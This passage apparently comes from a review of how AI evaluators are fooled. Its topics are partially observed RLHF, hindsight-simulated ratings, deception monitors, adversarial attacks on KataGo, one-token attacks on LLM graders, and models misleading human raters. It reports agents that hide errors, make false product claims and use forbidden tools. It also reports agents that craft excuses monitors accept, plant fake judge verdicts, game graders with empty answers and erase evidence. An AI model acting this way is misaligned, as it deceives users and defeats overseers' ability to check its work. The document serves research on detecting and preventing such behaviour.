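Under the policy that hides errors, the silent log justifies a score of −5 and the ordinary user gives −2. Surprisingly, the earlier split of the error into judgement and missing information puts all 3 points of overestimation under judgement. One can object, as with the diamond plans that came from a search, that the user can't tell the policy from the log. Training also keeps changing the policy, so a belief about it that was accurate a month ago may be out of date. Lang and colleagues call the ideal rater unrealistic and point out that someone who knew that much could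 estimate the policy's return without reading any logs.

When raters score observations without knowing the policy, sometimes no scoring method leads to the best policy. Suppose an agent can choose a, b or c. Outcomes b and c look identical, c is the best, and trying for c occasionally produces a. If the rater prefers how b and c look, the agent scores highest by choosing b, which always produces that look. If the rater prefers how a looks, the agent chooses a, so it doesn't choose c in either case.

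### Correcting for what the rater believed

Developers can also keep the rater's mistakes and correct for them afterwards. If they know what a rater believes on seeing each observation, they can look for a return function that would explain the rater's choices given those beliefs. Lang and Forré apply the idea to the robot hand. The rater approved of the hovering hand because they believed it was grasping the ball. Developers who know this can credit the approval to grasping and train the agent to grasp.

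Whether this recovers the true return depends on whether another return function could explain the same choices. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and they proved that it consists of exactly those changes to the rewards that leave the rater's expected return the same for every observation, up to an added constant.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The silent log could mean that the assistant stopped after Python or installed NumPy quietly, but the developers can calculate the value of stopping from logs that are not ambiguous:

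value of stopping after Python = value of (Python, then a visible NumPy failure) − value of (a visible NumPy failure alone) + value of doing nothing

With their numbers this is 0 − (−1) + 0 = 1. If the user believes a silent log means success with probability 0.1 and rates the log at 1.5, a quiet success must be worth (1.5 − 0.9 × 1) / 0.1 = 6, which is correct.

Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation gives the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that discards errors. The ratings therefore determine only the average value of the two outcomes. If the user considers them equally likely, adding 100 points to success with the command and subtracting 100 from success without it would fit the ratings equally well. A system that inferred those rewards would hide errors even if it had modelled the user's beliefs perfectly. Some return functions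 that fit the ratings lead to worse policies than ignoring the user's limited view altogether.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. The system learned rewards from all pairs of possible runs, then computed the best policy for those rewards. Ordinary RLHF missed the truly best policy in all four settings, while the version that corrected for beliefs found it in three. The corrected version failed in the first CUDA setting because of the ambiguity. The second CUDA setting had the same ambiguity, and they attributed the success there to luck. When they varied the penalties and beliefs, the learned behaviour switched at the calculated thresholds in all but four cases, which were in the NumPy example. This confirms the formulas in tiny worlds with about seven states, but real raters' beliefs are much harder to find out. Small mistakes in the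 assumed beliefs do only limited harm, however, if there is no ambiguity.

### Beliefs about features

People watching an agent don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, although the 2024 theory assumes they do. Lang and Forré replaced these probabilities with beliefs about a short list of features that the rater cares about, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. Each feature has a true strength in each run, and the rater forms a belief about that strength from an observation. The score is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values that feature.

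The two kinds of strength can differ for two reasons, which closely match the two errors. The rater may not see the full run, or may see all of it but be unable to judge some feature, as when someone reads every line of a mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. The same correction works in both cases because it requires knowing only what the rater believed, not why the belief was wrong.

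The rater's scores leave no ambiguity about the true return if the true feature list of every possible run is a weighted sum of the feature lists that the rater would believe after various observations. The run's true return is then the sum of the rater's scores for those observations, with the same weights. When developers know nothing in advance about which features can be valuable, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

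Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. In one example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid that contains a button, and the rater wants the hand to press it. The rater sees the scene only from below, which hides one of the two directions, much as the robot videos hide depth. The arrangements that matter are the hand and button in the same square, in neighbouring squares, and in diagonally opposite squares. If developers know that only pressing can earn a reward and that the orientation of the scene doesn't matter, three clips are enough to work out the value of pressing in each arrangement, one after another.

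Without the assumption about orientation, the rater's scores remain ambiguous. Adding a point for pressing in one arrangement and subtracting a point for pressing in its mirror image would not change the scores, because the rater considers the two arrangements equally likely after every clip.

Lang and Forré report no experiments. In practice, the hard part would be writing down a rater's features and beliefs. They suggest using a large AI model's internal features as a substitute, as long as the rater's concepts can be expressed as weighted sums of those features.

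Developers could also let the rater ask the AI system what happened out of view, but this requires eliciting the system's latent knowledge.

### Asking after the consequences are known

Other researchers have tried to give raters better information. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks at advice whose value depends on what happens next. A customer may be happy with a shopping assistant and regret the purchase a week later, but companies usually ask for a rating at the end of the conversation. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for raising the customer's expectations.

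Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. A language model simulates what the customer decides to buy and whether the product meets the customer's needs. As long as the simulator's prediction does not depend on the assistant's claims, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the prediction is inaccurate.

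They tested this on a simulated marketplace with three products per conversation, where only the assistant could see the product details. The utility of a purchase was −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. A second language model played both the customer and the evaluator.

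After training on immediate ratings, a small Llama model had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. For example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two products had 8K resolution, when none did. After training with simulated hindsight instead, its average rating was only 0.41, but its average utility rose to 0.18. The utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own small model simulated the hindsight.

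In one study, 200 people were about equally satisfied with both assistants at first, but their satisfaction with the two diverged once they learned how their purchases had turned out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
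| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from the one Lang and colleagues analysed. In the CUDA example from Lang and colleagues, the user can't see what the assistant did, whereas Liang's customer has to predict the future, and the assistant can influence the prediction. The two problems overlap in Liang's experiment, since the customer also can't see the product details and relies on the assistant's report of them.

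Hindsight helps only if the evaluator learns of the consequences. A hidden CUDA failure would soon be noticed when a program failed to run, but a subtle security flaw might go unnoticed for years. Liang and colleagues proved that the error from stopping a simulation early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible error is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. They simulated a single purchase in their experiments and expect long chains of events to need more elaborate simulations.

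### Giving a monitor the whole record

The remaining approach is to have another AI model read everything the rater misses. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues set this up as a game. An agent does a task and earns a reward based on the part a rater would see. A monitor reads the full record and either accuses the agent of deception or reports finding none. A third model, the verifier, checks any accusation. If the verifier confirms it, the monitor gains points and the agent loses some.

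In the CUDA example, the monitor would see the command that discards error messages, even though the user's log never mentions it. On average, hiding errors looks 1 point better than normal installation, and the assistant hides an error in half of its runs. A penalty of more than 2 points per hidden error would therefore remove the incentive to hide them.

Li and colleagues proved that, with a perfect verifier, the agent avoids deception in every equilibrium if the expected penalty exceeds the extra evaluation error that any deceptive policy gains. In an equilibrium, the monitor always makes the accusation that maximizes its reward, and the agent does the best it can given that monitor. The penalty condition is slightly stricter than necessary. In the CUDA example, it requires a penalty above 3 because it compares the penalty with the full gain of 1.5, without subtracting the 0.5 lost by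 hiding errors. An imperfect verifier is good enough if its average error on any accusation is below half the monitor's reward for a correct one and the penalty is large enough to allow for those errors.

To keep the verifier's job simple, the monitor has to name the suspicious behaviour, quote evidence from the record and explain how the two are connected. A program checks that the quotations are genuine, then the verifier judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. Without this check on quotations, the verifier wrongly approved about half of the monitor's bad accusations, and the agent went back to cheating almost all the time.

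They tested the method on three tasks. In a role-play, the agent has made a mistake or pursued a secret goal, and a user asks about it. In a question-answering task, the agent can look up the correct answers with a forbidden tool. In a simulated web shop, the agent can use two forbidden shortcuts. They first trained the agents on task reward alone, which taught them to cheat, and then tried to undo the cheating. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model. Honest success means completing the task without a forbidden tool.

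| Training | Deceptive answers in the role-play | Forbidden lookups in question answering | Honest success in question answering | Honest success in the web shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor that writes critiques | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor that trains alongside the agent | 7.2% | 0% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
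| The same, with a weaker monitor model | 5.6% | 0% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

Fixed monitors did badly in the role-play even though they had the full record. Deception fell at first, then rose sharply as the agent found wording that the monitor accepted, such as an invented but respectable reason for recommending expensive brands. Once the monitor accepted one such answer, training reinforced it. A fixed monitor is another evaluator with persistent mistakes, and more information does not remove them. The monitor that kept learning had to detect each new excuse as it appeared, and a 3-billion-parameter monitor managed this against an 8-billion-parameter agent.

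The honest agents received lower approval scores. In the role-play, the reward model gave the Qwen3-8B agent 2.41 after training with the adaptive monitor and 3.16 after training on task reward alone, because admitting a mistake pleases a user less than a smooth excuse does. The deception rates are based on labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed with human labels on 93.3% of 480 samples.

These agents are small by 2026 standards. The method also needs a complete record that the agent can't alter, so it can't handle a case like the internal OpenAI model that erased the evidence of how it had reached its answer. And because the monitor reads what human raters don't have time to read, its own judgement becomes the weak point.

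## Go programs that misjudge a board they see in full

In the board game Go, both players can see the whole board. They take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, but researchers have trained opponents that beat these programs but lose to human amateurs.

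Let U(s) be 1 if a player wins from position s when both sides play perfectly, and 0 otherwise. A Go program receives the whole board, along with the recent moves and the rules, so its observation o determines s. The score that the observation justifies, E(U | o), therefore equals U(s), and the information part of any error is zero. This is true however the opponent reached the position, whereas in the vault the split between the two kinds of error depended on how the plans were chosen.

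### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network's two main outputs are a policy head, which gives each next move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The network learns by playing against itself. The value head learns to predict who wins these games, and the policy head learns to propose the moves that KataGo's search favors.

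The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations. Each step, or visit, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the value head rates. The search then updates the average rating of every move on the path. On KataGo's own turns, it follows the move with the highest value of

average rating + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

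Here P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, n is the number that follow this move, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the move that is worst for KataGo.

Suppose α is 1 and N is 101. Move A has an average rating of 0.95, a probability of 0.6 and 80 positions, so its score is 0.95 + 0.07 = 1.02. Move B has an average rating of 0.90, a probability of 0.02 and one position, so its score is 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00. The search follows A again and makes about 30 more visits before it returns to B. If the value head also misjudges the positions that follow, the averages stay wrong until the search reaches positions that the value head rates correctly.

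### Training an opponent to win by playing badly

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Like any player, this adversary could only place stones or pass. It learned from its own moves in games against KataGo. When its search considered KataGo's replies, it got them by querying KataGo's network, without using the network's weights. The researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

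Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The adversary then passed, ending the game while it was ahead under the computer scoring rules. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value head gave KataGo a win probability above 99.5% after its last move, although KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. The adversary's own network predicted the results almost exactly from the same boards, so the information needed to predict them was available to KataGo.

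People would often say KataGo had won such a game, because human players agree to remove hopeless stones before they count. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules, and the researchers had turned off its options for human-style play. When they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing if passing could change the result, the adversary lost every game.

Training a new adversary against this protected version produced the cyclic attack, which doesn't depend on any dispute about scoring:

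1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed loop.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could still save the loop, for instance by capturing the small group inside it.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole loop.

The adversary used about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The table shows its results against KataGo without the rule about passing.

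| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and ranked as a novice.

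People can learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that top professionals almost never beat.

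### A danger in plain view

In the games KataGo lost, its value head typically gave it more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. In one game, KataGo could have saved its stones with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find. Instead it let the adversary complete the trap at move 189, after which it could not recover, though the game lasted another 109 moves.

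Small changes to a position show that the loop causes the error. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning. A Go program they had trained, searching 512 visits per move, put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they changed one stone to break the loop, the program's estimate fell to 1.7%, although Black was winning in both positions. Like the altered panda, the position with the loop is a sensitivity-based example, because the program's answer changed while the correct answer did not. The difference is that the altered image misrepresents the panda, while the Go program sees the actual board.

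Tseng and colleagues also proposed a test that closely matches the idea of a recoverable error. A system is "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could never improve the result much by handing some decisions to a person of ordinary skill. An improvement counts only if the person can achieve it consistently and on purpose, without hindsight. KataGo fails this test badly because an amateur can defend against the cyclic attacks virtually every time.

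A much weaker judge than KataGo gets the answer right in this case. Some of KataGo's other errors may be impossible for any judge that people could build to detect, because nobody can calculate perfect play on a full-sized board.

Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained similar opponents in 2020 for contests between simulated humanoid robots. These opponents won by behaving oddly rather than by competing well, and in such contests small changes in the target's movements are often enough to make it lose. The opponent changed only its own behaviour and did not alter the target's observations, so the error resembles a misjudgement more than a misleading observation. The example fits less well than Go because a policy for choosing movements failed, not an evaluator that scored an outcome. The robots also performed below human level, so general lack of skill could explain their losses, but not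 KataGo's.

### Training on the dangerous positions

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked positions with loops. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variants. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

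Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that used a new form of the loop to win 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. They also found the gift attack, which won 91% at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, so the information was available to it.

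Wu added positions from both attacks in February 2024. By May, the first attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. But another adversary, which built a larger loop, then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

The repair may be slow partly because of how the value head learns. Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained that most of the improvement was in positions close to the final capture. That improvement has to spread backwards, through successive versions of the network, to the much earlier moves that decide the game. Self-play may also hide the problem. If KataGo misses the capture when it plays either colour, a prediction that the loop will survive can match the training games even though correct play would capture it.

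### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues next tried a more systematic defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the adversary against the repaired program. Each repaired program soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and it also beat the earlier adversaries.

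The last adversary still won 42% of games against the final program at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had never played the earlier repaired programs, was trained with only about 5% of the compute used to train the final program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096, so the repairs did make some attacks much harder to scale up to more visits.

All the adversaries in the nine rounds attacked loops, which differed in size, location and the stones inside. A person who can beat one of these adversaries would almost certainly beat them all, but the program's training did not carry over reliably from one variation to the next. The repeated training also made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go, though it remained far stronger than any human.

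The nine attacks took 18 times as much compute as the nine repairs. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but finding those attacks would take much more compute than training against them.

### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large loops. To test the idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top professionals and won two of three games against them.

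It was still vulnerable to loops. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training. A version trained further won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat.

The table compares the best cyclic attacks on the defended programs at 65,536 visits per move. The compute figures include the compute used for the earlier adversaries that each attacker started from.

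| Defended program | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 35% | 11% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because its attacker had used far more compute than the transformer had. The other figures depend on which attacks the researchers found, so each program is at least as vulnerable as its figure shows. The same adversary, trained against the May 2024 network, produced the results in the first two rows.

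Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates the two. According to Tseng and colleagues, this network was more robust on a set of looped positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

They have mostly ruled out network type as the cause and suspect self-play instead. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may have little reason to explore such positions.

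### What more search can fix

Search can correct a misjudgement when the loss is close enough for the search to reach. Wang, Gleave and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. The win rate of the gift attack, in which the loss always comes a few moves after the mistake, also drops sharply above 1,024 visits.

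In a cyclic attack the adversary can put more moves between the mistake and the capture. Against KataGo with about 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape. Against KataGo with 10 million visits, an adversary that had trained against more search increased the gap to 8.4 moves. In five positions that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move when given 1 billion.

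### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives no sign that the problem has gone away, though there are few direct tests. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists adversarial policies among the known imperfections of programs like KataGo, but it relies on the earlier experiments. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger, stronger KataGo networks released from May 2024 onward.

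They had suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in a different two-player game. Almost all the players trained with two-player methods, including population methods, were harder to exploit than a player trained alone. But an opponent trained specifically against each player eventually won more than half its games, so none of the methods came close to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

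## Judges misled by answers they can read in full

A Go program can misjudge a position even though it has complete information about the board. Evaluators of written work make the same kind of mistake when they approve a wrong answer despite having the full answer and everything needed to check it. Some of the errors they miss are obvious to anyone who looks, while others take more time to find than the evaluators have.

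### Graders that accept an empty answer

When a maths problem has a known answer, developers often use a language model to check new responses against it, because a simple program can miss correct answers written in an unusual form. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs YES or NO. During training, the model that wrote the response gets a reward for each YES.

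Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed a flaw in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and consisted of opening phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

They then gave a range of graders ten responses that contain no answer: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers, including "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often some of the graders accepted them across five sets of questions. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

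| Grader | Average acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, a specialised grader | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after the repair | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These are errors of judgement. An empty answer makes no claim that could mislead anyone, unlike a coding agent's false report of success, and a person given the same three texts would reject it immediately.

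Giving the grader less information helped. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-domain questions. More computation did not reliably help. Having the grader reason in writing and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

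For the repair, they kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled these fragments NO. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary graded examples. None of the ten test responses was among the fragments. The repaired grader agreed with people on ordinary answers about as well as a grader trained without the fragments. But Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched automatically for other short strings and still fooled the repaired grader on roughly 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the question set.

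### Which flaws training finds

A grader's flaw affects training only if the model produces the response that exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) define exposure as the rate at which a model produces a given kind of empty answer multiplied by the rate at which the grader accepts it. Suppose a model writes 256 responses per training step. If 3% of them are "Thought process:" and the grader accepts 60% of those, the model receives about 4.6 undeserved rewards per step. If 0.6% are a lone bracket and the grader accepts 90% of those, the model receives about 1.4.

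The researchers' small Qwen model almost never wrote such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds they studied, so they trained the model to write them by replacing about a quarter of the examples in an earlier round of training with empty answers. The model then learned to exploit the grader in 12 of 36 main runs. The first kind of answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

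The model exploited the grader only on hard problems. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, scaled by how much the scores vary. An attempt that earns the only YES in its group gets a scaled score of about 2.5, but if six attempts succeed, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, the empty answer is often the only one the grader accepts.

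A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. Of two related graders, the model exploited the more accurate one (0.979 against 0.933) in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in one run. Newer graders may be harder to fool this way, since Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 test strings.

Judges that reject empty answers can still be fooled by plausible wrong ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models trained against language-model graders on grade-school maths exploited the graders with ordinary wrong solutions. A panel of graders adds less protection than its size suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, cites a finding that the errors of nine leading AI judges overlap so much that the panel is worth about two independent votes.

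Longer answers fool AI judges as well. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares AI judges with human graders on university-level proofs. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave zero to solvers who missed this and submitted "proofs", while the AI judges gave them credit. In another problem, half of the statement was false, and some solvers correctly gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 gave one of them 0.75 out of 1, taking off points for not proving the false half.

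### Human raters with three or ten minutes

People reject a blank answer easily, but they can miss errors that take time to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes this worse. They used two tasks:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
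- In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

The 35 raters for the reading task were experienced readers, and the 10 for programming were students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

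Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
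| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not putting in less effort.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. This code was harder to follow, so raters relied on writing tests, and some wrong programs passed all the raters' tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let raters find the fault.

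### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code for these experiments and argue that the training set-up exaggerated the effect. On the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the model could not have worked out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model didn't receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

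They retrained a newer Llama model with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found almost no gain. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the other two set-ups. On programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and that a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense programs.

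*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that many companies train on shortened texts. Wen's team withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

The experiment included both a judge without the passage and judges without the time to read it, which the reply treats as equivalent. The reward model received too little information to judge the answer, like the raters who watched the robot hand from one side. The human raters had the whole passage and still accepted more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so its result still stands for those answers. Their objection applies to the claim that ordinary training produces such answers. It seems strong on the reading task, because answering correctly was the easier way to score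 well when the reward model could check the answers.

### What a time limit does to the distinction

A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In three minutes, a rater can read a fifth of it or search for a few key phrases. An unlimited judge would find the error from the same material, so the error is recoverable by the definition used for the diamond, but the actual rater may have had little chance of finding it.

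The earlier split of the error into judgement and missing information can allow for this with one more term, which is again an original analysis. Let V_B(o) be the score that a well-calibrated judge would give after making the best use of a limited budget B, such as three minutes:

V(o) − U(s) = (V(o) − V_B(o)) + (V_B(o) − E(U | o)) + (E(U | o) − U(s))

The first bracket is the error the judge could have avoided within the budget, the second is the error due to the budget, and the third is the error due to missing information.

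Suppose 100 arguments look equally convincing after three minutes of careful checking, and 60 of them support the right answer. The best score a rater can give any of them in three minutes is then 0.60. A rater gives 0.80 to one of the wrong ones, which a full reading would score at 0. The total error is 0.80, of which 0.20 was avoidable and 0.60 is due to the time limit. None of it comes from missing information. When a rater accepts a response that consists only of "Thought process:", nearly all of the error is avoidable, because a rater can reject that response in a second.

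Errors caused by the rater's limited time could arguably count as missing information, since an unread page affects the score no more than a withheld one, and the rater can't tell the 40 wrong arguments apart. But more time or a faster reader would expose the wrong argument, while no amount of studying replayed footage would reveal a theft.

Almost every error also counts as recoverable if the judge is assumed to have unlimited computation. Such a judge could work out perfect play from any Go position, and could perhaps deduce the theft in the guarded vault from the planned actions alone. Asking whether an error is recoverable is therefore useful only for a judge that developers could actually provide.

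Training can also increase the share of raters' mistakes that comes from limited time. The tangled programs contained all the information a rater needed, but it took longer to extract. A developer who measured before training how much raters miss in ten minutes would underestimate how much they miss afterwards.

### Critiques that point to the flaw

Finding a flaw often takes much longer than confirming one that someone else pointed out. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) tested this with eight language models, using a much stronger model's verdicts as the standard. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched the stronger model's 95.3% of the time.

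A critique can therefore help a judge avoid an error that its budget would otherwise cause. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge only has to try that input. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model wrote the answer, and another copy of that model acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's verdicts were better when it heard both the author and the critic than when it heard only the author. In those three, it accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often.

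In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked less after hearing a critic, and accepted its disagreement as evidence instead of verifying it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Additional rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit and used fewer resources.

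Training against the judge is a harder test, because the critic may learn to fool the judge too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own verdict. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

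In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not collapse afterwards, compared with peaks of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the final answers.

Critiques had to be limited to 150 words, because in early trials without a limit the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words, the critic often invented quotations and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the loss in accuracy. The weakened judge could do less reasoning of its own, so it relied more on what the debaters told it, whether true or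 false.

### Answers split into steps

To make checking easier, Kenton and colleagues asked the solver for short, numbered steps that the judge could examine one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics.

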